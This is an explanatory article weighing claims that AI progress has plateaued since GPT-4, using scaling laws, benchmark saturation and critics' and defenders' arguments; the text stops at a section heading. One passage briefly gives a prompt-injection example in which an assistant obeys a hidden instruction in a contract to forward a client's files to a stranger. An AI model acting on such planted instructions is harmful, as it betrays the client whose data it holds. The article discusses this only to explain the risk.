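# Has AI Progress Plateaued Since GPT-4? The Arguments from Reasoning, Simple Errors and Manipulation

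## What GPT-4 was and what a plateau would mean

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. It did much better than earlier models on a wide range of tests, and people have since judged progress in artificial intelligence by comparing newer models with it. Since 2024, a number of critics have argued that there has been little progress. They say that newer models reason hardly any better than GPT-4, that they still make mistakes a child would avoid, and that nobody can stop people from tricking them into misbehaving or giving away private data. Their opponents think the models have improved enormously. The two sides often mean different things by "progress" and "plateau", and the differences are hard to see without some idea of how developers build these models.

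### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, chunks that are often several letters long. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot writes an answer by repeating this a few hundred or a few thousand times.

The model learns these probabilities in training. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. They track progress with the loss, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss for that token is about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 if *p* is 0.9.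 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is awkward to use. According to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch page, the training text contains right and wrong solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and every sort of opinion, so the base model may respond to a question in ways far from what the user wanted. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. For GPT-4 this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and post-trained models did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. In 2023, then, ability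 seemed to come from pre-training, while post-training taught the model to respond as users wanted, so it was natural to expect further progress from bigger pre-training runs.

A model can also perform better by doing more computation while it answers, which is called inference compute. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it does very little on a hard question that demands an immediate answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, it does more computation, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) traces how this developed. At first, users simply prompted models to show their steps. Then researchers trained models on the steps themselves. In a method called STaR, they had a model generate explanations, trained it on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated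 the cycle. Current reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and they write a long chain of steps before replying. "Reasoning" is a product label here. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) uses "reasoning model" for systems whose effort the user can turn up or down, and makes no claim about whether such systems really think.

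### Scaling and its built-in slowdown

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data and computation. It became the industry's main strategy because its results were so regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in all three quantities, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI used such a law on GPT-4 itself. Its researchers fitted the formula

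L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained with about a ten-thousandth of the computation, and shortly after the big run began they predicted its final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training set. The prediction OpenAI made was very accurate.

In the formula, C is the training computation, *b* is a small negative number, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, because some of what people write next is unpredictable. If *b* = −0.05, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, so each step takes more computation than the last and reduces the loss by less. The loss curve therefore flattens even when the scaling law holds perfectly, and smaller gains from each new run don't necessarily mean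 that the law has failed.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is not a direct measure of its abilities. OpenAI was able to predict GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, but said that other abilities remained hard to forecast. On one reasoning task, hindsight neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that scaling laws are observed patterns that may break down beyond the range anyone has tried, and that they predict technical measurements rather than usefulness.

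### Benchmarks, and how they wear out

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best known in GPT-4's day was MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, based partly on what they call an educated guess.

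They built it because earlier tests had saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separated good models from better ones. Models scored above humans on GLUE, a language test from 2018, within a year, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, remained useful for about another year. Scores on a saturated benchmark stay flat even if models keep improving.

Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. Models train on huge crawls of the web, which include test questions and their answers, so a high score may reflect memory. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied the problem systematically in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. While checking GPT-4, OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had slipped into the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. For the exams, it ran a second version without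 the questions the model had seen and reported the lower of the two scores. A cleaner method is to use a test that did not exist when the model was trained. Ku did this with a law school admission test from April 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

GPT-4's reputation owes a good deal to the models that came before it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this increase let GPT-3 do tasks it had not been specifically trained for after seeing a few examples in the prompt, or none, an ability mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-3 was still built to complete text, and getting good work out of it took skill. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, followed plain instructions. GPT-4 followed them better and accepted images as well as text, though at first the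 public got only the text version, through a paid ChatGPT subscription or a waiting list for developers.

GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for June 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 23 points above the forecast and three months before its date.

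The exam results drew more attention. On a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release about a paper by one of the university's law professors, called the result an "enormous leap". On an advanced school calculus exam, GPT-4 got 4 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 got 1. The gains were uneven. Both models got 2 out of 5 in English language and composition, and GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems. Human raters preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 real user prompts. OpenAI said the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation and showed once a task was complex enough. Anyone who judges later models by chatting with them has the same difficulty.

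The size of the jump to GPT-4 depends on the starting point. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher on MMLU than GPT-3, released a little under three years earlier, and 16.4 points higher than GPT-3.5. Only 13.6 points remained between GPT-4 and a perfect score, so no later model could repeat either gain on that test.

GPT-4's faults were public from the day it was released. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported in *Fortune* that key limitations remained alongside the improvements. OpenAI's own list included hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), simple reasoning errors inconsistent with the model's other abilities, gullibility towards users' obviously false claims, and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). Complaints about simple errors and manipulation can therefore be compared with a documented baseline.

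The baseline for scaling is much worse because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from its report how much of the gain over GPT-3 came from scale and how much from better methods, so it is hard to show that the same amount of scaling now produces smaller gains.

### Four claims that people run together

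People who say that AI has plateaued since GPT-4 may be making any of four claims, and different critics hold different combinations of them.

- The scaling claim: larger pre-trained models have stopped giving large gains.
- The reasoning claim: the ability to reason has barely risen, by any route.
- The simple-error claim: models still make mistakes that a child would not.
- The manipulation claim: nobody has solved the problem of people tricking models into misbehaving or leaking private data.

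Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the computation and sees almost no improvement. The developer then trains the older, smaller model to write out its steps, and it solves problems neither model could solve before. In that case, the scaling claim is true and the reasoning claim is false.

Conversely, scaling could keep working while reasoning stalls. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could recite the order of operations in arithmetic but still completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. If a much larger successor knew every rule in every textbook but applied them no better, its scores on knowledge tests would rise sharply without any improvement in its reasoning.

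A model can improve greatly on both counts and still make simple errors. It might prove new theorems and still miscount the letters in a word, because it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

Vulnerability to manipulation is separate from both reasoning ability and simple errors. An assistant may summarise a contract flawlessly and then obey a hidden instruction in it to forward the client's files to a stranger, much as a capable accountant can pay a forged invoice. Such an instruction is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A timetable service that can only return train departures is almost impossible to abuse in this way, though it cannot reason at all.

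The reasoning claim covers reasoning "by any route", but many critics mean something narrower, which may be called core intelligence: the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without help from recall, extra computation or practice on the test. A gain from longer answers may not count under that definition, but it plainly counts under the broader one. It can also be unclear whether a comparison measures a model or the larger system around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools for it and keeps track of the task. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. If such a system beats GPT-4, some of the gain may come from the software around the models, and whether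 that is progress in intelligence depends on the definition used.

### Three senses of "plateau"

Even someone who has settled on one of the four claims may mean three things by saying that progress has plateaued.

The mildest meaning of a plateau is that improvement has slowed. The OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, drew up scenarios for 2030 with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They compare this slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and continued more slowly once researchers had exhausted the easy finds.

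In a stronger sense, a plateau means that AI capability has stopped rising. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots.

The strongest claim is that models of this kind have a ceiling they cannot pass, however much anyone spends. A lack of progress does not establish a ceiling, because progress can stop for other reasons. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, and airlines gave it up mainly because of cost and noise rather than physical limits.

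A slowdown, a halt in progress and a ceiling need different evidence. Measurements over time can show a slowdown if the scale has equal steps, which test percentages do not have near the top. Showing a halt requires flat scores on a benchmark that still has room for improvement. Flat scores cannot prove a ceiling, however long they last. That requires an argument for why this kind of system must fail, and the argument has to hold for every new method developers try. "Models have barely improved since GPT-4" is a claim about the level, while "language models will never reason reliably" is a claim about a ceiling, so the first could be false and the second true.

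## The critics' case that models have barely improved since GPT-4

The best-known critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, he published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), a commentary for *Fortune*, he recalled arguing that scaling made models better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding. Marcus agrees that GPT-4 was vastly better than GPT-3 but criticizes what came after it.

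### Flat scores and a crowd at GPT-4's level

Marcus set out that complaint in April 2024 in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, a response to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had written that the capabilities of large language models (LLMs) were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus found that the study behind the claim had instead measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That trend could continue for years without any model becoming more capable.

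Marcus plotted MMLU scores for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to see whether ability was still rising. The published scores rose by 11.5 points from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by 42.5 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The latest version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just released, came thirteen months after GPT-4 and scored only slightly higher. Marcus called this tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

Marcus himself raised the objection that gains shrink near the top of a scale, which statisticians call restriction of range. He guessed that the practical maximum on MMLU might be 95%, and his "gut sense" was that models hadn't reached it. GPT-4 cut the error rate from GPT-3's 56.1% to 13.6%, or by about three quarters. Another cut of that size would bring a model to about 97%, which is above Marcus's guess at the maximum. So a model as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3 would have gained about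 ten points at most. GPT-4 Turbo gained nowhere near ten points, so the graph does show that it was not a leap of that size. But OpenAI may not have intended it to be one. Marcus had "always suspected" that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but he offered no evidence, and a small gain is what one would expect from a tuned-up GPT-4.

His better evidence came from Connections, a daily *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort sixteen words into four hidden groups. He estimated that bright people get 90% or more, and no model was close. Using data from Lech Mazur, who tests models on these puzzles, he found a big gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 but only modest gains from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. This is the right kind of test for a plateau because scores had plenty of room to rise, but it covers only one kind of word puzzle, and modest gains are a slowdown rather than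 a halt.

Marcus also pointed out that five to seven recent models from different companies were about level with GPT-4 and none was decisively ahead. If many well-funded teams reach the same level, perhaps the approach they share can't take them further. But the same pattern would appear if competitors were still catching up with a leader. Marcus was writing little more than a year after GPT-4's release, and GPT-4 had come nearly three years after GPT-3. Finally, he said nobody had solved the problems he had warned of in 2022, hallucinations and "stupid errors".

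### Orion, and Hoel's version of the argument

In November 2024 the critics got evidence from inside the industry when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement than its predecessors had been. Marcus cited the report in *CONFIRMED* (2024) and quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said the industry was adding chips at the same rate and "not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it".

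Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, made the fullest statement of the argument at that time. He first called his essay *AI progress has plateaued at GPT-4 level* and later changed the title to *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*. The new title is a weaker claim because it allows for some improvement on GPT-4. Hoel thought that models had at best reached an occasional "GPT-4.5ish" level, with fewer hallucinations and more relevant answers.

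He quoted a TechCrunch summary saying that employees who tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models but less of an improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. He also quoted The Information's report that Orion did better on language tasks but might not beat earlier models at coding. These are anonymous accounts of an unfinished model, and the two critics were drawing on the same leak. Hoel said he wouldn't have given the leak much credence by itself. He was persuaded because people who had believed in scaling were now saying similar things, above all Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

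Sutskever was in a good position to know, though as the head of a new rival to OpenAI he also had a reason to say the old method was finished. More importantly, he was talking about pre-training, so his remark is good evidence for the scaling claim but does not address whether models can improve in other ways.

Hoel gave several reasons to doubt the improvements that companies did report. He noted that no model had made significant progress on MMLU since early 2023. He thought developers were fitting models to well-known benchmarks ("teaching to the test") and selectively announcing the benchmarks that showed gains, and that private tests gave less favorable results, as with GPT-4o in summer 2024. He also cited research on political persuasion in which leading models wrote messages barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of the size or smaller.

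Some of these points conflict. Hoel quoted the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who had looked at random MMLU questions and concluded that they were "good tests of memorization, not of intelligence". If Patel is right, flat MMLU scores show that models have stopped gaining factual knowledge, but not much about their reasoning. The critics can't easily dismiss MMLU as a memory test and also cite it as evidence that intelligence has stalled.

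Hoel's argument from unreleased models is weaker. He said that companies were holding back models "almost certainly" because they didn't live up to the hype, and gave the example of Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had shown off almost a year earlier and not released. OpenAI released it the month after he said this. He also thought that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were probably failed attempts at GPT-5 under humbler names. But a company may also hold back a model because it costs too much to run or because safety tests aren't finished, and outsiders usually can't tell the reason.

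Hoel knew that companies were counting on models that "think" for longer, but he expected less from these models than the companies did because he thought they were only searching through more possible answers.

### Why progress would stall

Hoel and Marcus disagree about the cause. Marcus had long argued that language models couldn't reason about cause and effect because they only fit curves to data. Hoel thought events had refuted this. He wrote that models "obviously can reason about causation now" and that critics had predicted a wall several orders of magnitude of scale too early. But he agreed that models had never fully stopped behaving like autocompleters, since they still got simple questions wrong, such as how many Rs are in "strawberry".

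Hoel's main explanation was a shortage of training data. If a model is essentially a product of its training text, it can at best approximate human ability at tasks with a lot of good text, and progress follows an S-curve that flattens as the text runs out. Hoel believed the companies had already used up most of it. This would also explain why different companies' models resembled each other so closely, since they had all learned from much the same material. Companies could train on model-written text, but Hoel noted the known danger of model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output get worse. He suspected that the companies had tried it without much success.

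Marcus thinks the main problem is how neural networks generalise. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM* from around the end of 2024, he went back to an experiment he had published in 1998. He had trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones.

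This happens because every even number ends in 0 in binary (6 is 110) and every odd number ends in 1 (7 is 111). During training, the correct last digit was always 0, so a network that always put a 0 there made no mistakes, and training did not push it to learn anything else. A person would have guessed the rule "copy the input". Marcus calls this problem distribution shift. The network does well on cases like its training examples (interpolation) and badly on cases that differ from them in kind (extrapolation). He believes that today's models have the same fault on a much larger scale, and told Hoffmann that a recent paper by six researchers at Apple had shown this.

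If Hoel is right, a large new source of good data would restart progress, but Marcus thinks AI needs a different design. He calls it neurosymbolic, a design in which neural networks recognise patterns and explicit rules and symbols, as in conventional software, do the reasoning. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. On a three-block version, a hybrid system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that neither kind of system had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models couldn't finish. The neural models were built for controlling robots, and the puzzle has a simple exact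 solution, so this is close to the best possible case for a symbolic planner. It's much less clear how to write the rules for a task such as drafting a contract.

Distribution shift also supports a weaker conclusion than Marcus sometimes suggests. It implies that a model will fail on questions far enough from its training data, but developers can reduce the number of such questions by training on more kinds of problem. It is therefore better support for a ceiling than for a halt in progress since 2023. Hoel's point about data would explain a halt.

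### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented as a stopgap. That month, Marcus made a similar point in a *Fortune* commentary about Grok 3, a competing model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had said that it used 15 times the computation of Grok 2, but Marcus found that it invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle.

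GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert, but many users were disappointed. In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025), one of his most widely read pieces, Marcus said that GPT-5 was barely better than xAI's Grok 4, a month older, and on some measures worse. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while Grok 4 scored 16%. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored 65.7% and Grok 4 scored 66.7%.

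Those scores show that OpenAI had lost its lead, but they are weak evidence about progress since GPT-4, because Grok 4 was itself a new model. GPT-4 had looked like a leap partly because people compared it with GPT-3, which was almost three years old. They compared GPT-5 with models that were only weeks or months old, which made it look less impressive. Frequent small releases can add up to a large change even if none feels like a leap.

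Marcus's stronger point was that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess, got the parts of objects wrong in pictures, and hallucinated. He cited a new Arizona State University study, which concluded that step-by-step reasoning in language models was "a brittle mirage" that disappeared outside the training distribution. He took this to mean that the many disappointing attempts at a GPT-5-level model had failed for a fundamental reason. He also wrote that hitting a wall meant "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others," which is a much weaker claim than a general plateau.

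He also said he would have been impressed by a system that could go a week without people finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". That standard is hard to meet because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, some of them looking for errors, so even a very rare one will turn up within hours. A collection of examples shows that a type of error still happens, but finding out whether it has become rarer requires giving old and new models the same questions and counting the errors.

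In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*, attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger pre-training runs. Some time after GPT-4, companies found that this approach was yielding smaller gains, and from about the autumn of 2024 they put their effort into post-training. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and said the industry had been tuning its existing cars since GPT-4. On his account, this explains why scores on particular benchmarks kept rising while the large leaps in practical usefulness stopped. For the claim about usefulness he relied largely on Marcus, who told him that he didn't hear many companies saying that 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 ones. This was Marcus's impression, and neither he nor Newport offered a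 measurement.

Michael Rovatsos, who works on AI at the University of Edinburgh, made the most cautious version of the argument in *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* (2025). He thought the main innovation in GPT-5 was the router that chooses between its models. OpenAI hadn't announced any new algorithm or training data behind the "thinking" model, and he speculated that it might just query existing models repeatedly. GPT-5 had scored 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against a reported 44% for Grok 4, and had got a map of North America wrong. The router, he wrote, "may well be an admission" that language models can't improve much further towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. But Rovatsos also noted that routing would make GPT-5 cheaper to use, and a company with as many users as OpenAI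 has good reason to send easy questions to a cheaper model even if it expects its best models to keep improving.

### The argument as premises

No single critic states the whole case in one place. Assembled from their texts, it goes like this:

1. Up to GPT-4, each much larger model was far better than the one before. (Observation.)
2. Since GPT-4, larger models have brought smaller gains. (Observation, though for Orion it depends on anonymous employees.)
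3. The gains are smaller because the models have improved less, and not because the tests ran out of room at the top. (Inference. Connections is the best evidence for it.)
4. The improvements that did appear came mainly from training for particular tasks, from extra computation at answer time and from software around the model. (Developers' use of all three is an observation. "Mainly" is an inference.)
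5. Improvements of that sort are not improvements in core intelligence. (A definition, so evidence alone can't settle it.)
6. Models still invent facts and still break simple rules, as GPT-4 did. (Observation, from examples.)
7. They do so because they can't generalise far beyond their training data. (Inference.)

Therefore, core intelligence has barely risen since GPT-4, and more scaling won't raise it much.

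The definition matters most, because without it the premises support only the scaling claim. Someone could accept every observation on the list and still think that models reason far better than GPT-4 did. But the definition also lets a critic attribute almost any improvement in test scores to something other than intelligence, so a critic who uses it should say in advance which result would count as a real gain. Marcus has done this to some extent. He proposed a test in which a system watches a new film and explains the characters' motives and the jokes, and at the end of 2024 he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks.

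### What the critics have said in 2026

Marcus made the case most bluntly at the start of the year, in *Let's be honest, Generative AI isn't going all that well* (2026). He argued that nobody can trust language models, that much of what they do is memorisation, that they add little measurable value, and that scaling isn't going well and probably won't fix any of these problems. He supported the point about value with the Remote Labor Index, on which AI could do only about 2.5% of jobs.

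In February, he and two colleagues replied in *Nature* to an essay that said AGI had already arrived. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026), argues that success on benchmarks isn't evidence of general intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly. The three also described a study in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while models answered confidently even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty.

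This is a reason to distrust inferences from test scores, whether the critics' flat scores or the companies' rising ones. It doesn't imply a plateau, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the models as "increasingly sophisticated" approximations. Some of their economic evidence is also old, since two of the workplace studies they cite date from 2023, before companies were selling reasoning models.

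Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, came to doubt language models by a different route from Marcus. When Marcus published his "wall" article in 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI was not hitting a wall. He has since founded AMI Labs to build world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), Roberto Pieraccini, a veteran speech recognition researcher, writes that the leading supporters of world models, including LeCun, see language models as a "dead end" on the road to real intelligence. LeCun still believes in neural networks and hasn't adopted Marcus's symbolic approach. He claims that language models have a limit, not that they have stopped improving. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* (2025) presented a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers as support for Marcus, but the survey also pointed to a limit, concluding that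 the current approach was "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

Marcus was more positive about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99% with a different harness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written the same day, Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and said that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". The organisation that runs the test had found that Astra built a compact symbolic model of each environment. Marcus, who has campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He marked the post as very tentative. He didn't know how robust the ability was, he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and as far as he knew no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with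 Brundage.

So at least one prominent critic no longer holds the reasoning claim in its broad form. A year earlier he had used GPT-5's poor result on the previous version of the same puzzles to criticize that model. In September he instead disputed whether Astra was AGI. According to *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), a report in the Mexican magazine *Expansión*, he accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but objected that OpenAI's supporters were declaring victory without a definition of AGI.

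Marcus can fit these gains into his theory by crediting the conventional code around the models. *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), a November column for the Argentine site Infobae, discusses an interview in which he said that companies have been adding such code since late 2023, and that everyone does it but nobody wants to admit it. As an example, the column cites Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, whose code the company accidentally published in March 2026. It ran to more than 500,000 lines, and academics estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

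Counting lines doesn't show which part supplies the ability, though, and the columnist's own experience building such systems for companies suggests that the models matter a great deal. Until 2025, he says, he and others in the field wrote rules for every case, because a model working alone for ten steps would go off course. Now the model supplies the expertise, and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. Pieraccini built a travel-booking assistant in several ways and found that, for the same amount of computation, one frontier model with tools did as well as elaborate arrangements of several agents. He hasn't yet published the details, and his single model still had a harness. But if more scaffolding were the main source of ability, the elaborate versions should have done better.

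By mid-November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus was writing mostly about money. He said that models were still unreliable and poor at following instructions. He acknowledged "an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going into them. He also listed falls in AI companies' share prices, but these reflect what investors expect to earn and are poor evidence of what the models can do.

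People who don't believe in a plateau make similar-sounding complaints. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in late November that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He described great progress in one respect and a step backwards in another.

The critics' positions on the four claims are less uniform than the word "plateau" suggests:

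| Critic | Scaling has stopped paying | Reasoning has barely improved | Simple errors persist | Manipulation is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes | Partly in 2025; credits GPT-6 Astra with an apparent advance | Yes | Says models can't reliably follow rules |
| Hoel (2024) | Yes | Yes, for core intelligence, but grants causal reasoning | Yes | No claim |
| Newport (2025) | Yes | Only narrow gains | No claim | No claim |
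| Rovatsos (2025) | Tentatively | Undecided whether models truly reason | Yes | No claim |
| LeCun | Sees language models as a dead end | Claims a ceiling, not a stall | No claim | No claim |

The critics say little about manipulation. Marcus comes closest when he argues that models can't be relied on to obey an instruction such as "don't lie", because they don't grasp the abstract principle. He told Axios in December 2025 that "you can't really align them" (*Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025), meaning that developers can't make models dependably do what people intend. If he is right, a model may also break a developer's rule against revealing private data, however well it reasons.

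## The case that models have improved greatly since GPT-4

A few weeks after GPT-5 came out, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) in his newsletter Obsolete. The article disputed the press coverage of the launch, including Newport's article. Lovely thought it unfair to compare GPT-5 with rival models a few months old when GPT-4 had been compared with GPT-3.

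Lovely compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 could handle at most about 33,000 tokens at a time, and GPT-5 could handle 400,000. A million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69, and at least 136 newer models scored higher than GPT-4. Capacity and price have little to do with core intelligence, so only the composite is relevant to the critics' argument. But any composite score for GPT-4 is likely to be partly an estimate. When Lovely searched for GPT-4's results on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite, he found just one, for a later version of the model.

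He also offered an explanation for why people missed the change. ChatGPT's first users were on GPT-3.5, which was already dated, so GPT-4 came as a shock. After that, competing companies released models almost as soon as they had trained them, and each one was only a little better than the last. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with double-digit gains on some of the hardest maths, programming and science tests. Lovely thought it would have seemed worthy of the name GPT-5. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, those gains were no longer new, and they were mostly in technical fields, where few users could see them.

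Lovely had once sounded like the critics. In June 2024 he wrote, "We haven't seen anything more than marginal improvements in the year+ since GPT-4", and predicted that the next generation would be a smaller jump. He quoted that prediction in a November 2024 post for The Obsolete Newsletter and credited Marcus's April article as one of his reasons for it. By then he thought that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller returns, but that models which "think" for longer might offer another way to make progress. In 2025 he still allowed that GPT-5 might be a relative slowdown, but he called it a "massive step up" from GPT-4.

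### Why small gains can be large

In one of the articles Lovely criticised, Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Lovely asked which benchmarks he meant, Wilkins gave two examples. On MMLU, GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. Lovely replied that both tests were close to saturation.

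Counting errors shows how much this matters. A model that goes from 86% to 92% gains six points, which looks small, but its errors fall from 14 in every hundred questions to 8. That removes 43% of them. A model that goes from 50% to 56% also gains six points and removes only 12% of its errors. On HumanEval, GPT-4 removed 67% of GPT-3's errors and GPT-5 removed 80% of GPT-4's, so by this measure the second step was the larger one. (The HumanEval problems had been public for years by 2025, so contamination may have helped GPT-5.)

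The same arithmetic applies to Marcus's MMLU chart. A later model that scored 92% would beat GPT-4 by only 5.6 points, so the line would appear to flatten, even though the model would make 41% fewer errors. If the practical maximum is 95%, as Marcus guessed, that model would have achieved about 65% of the possible improvement.

Marcus's description of a plateau was fair as of April 2024, since GPT-4 Turbo removed few of GPT-4's errors, but it is a mistake to extend it to later models. Error counts become unreliable near a perfect score, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but may depend on a few badly written questions.

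### The Epoch Capabilities Index

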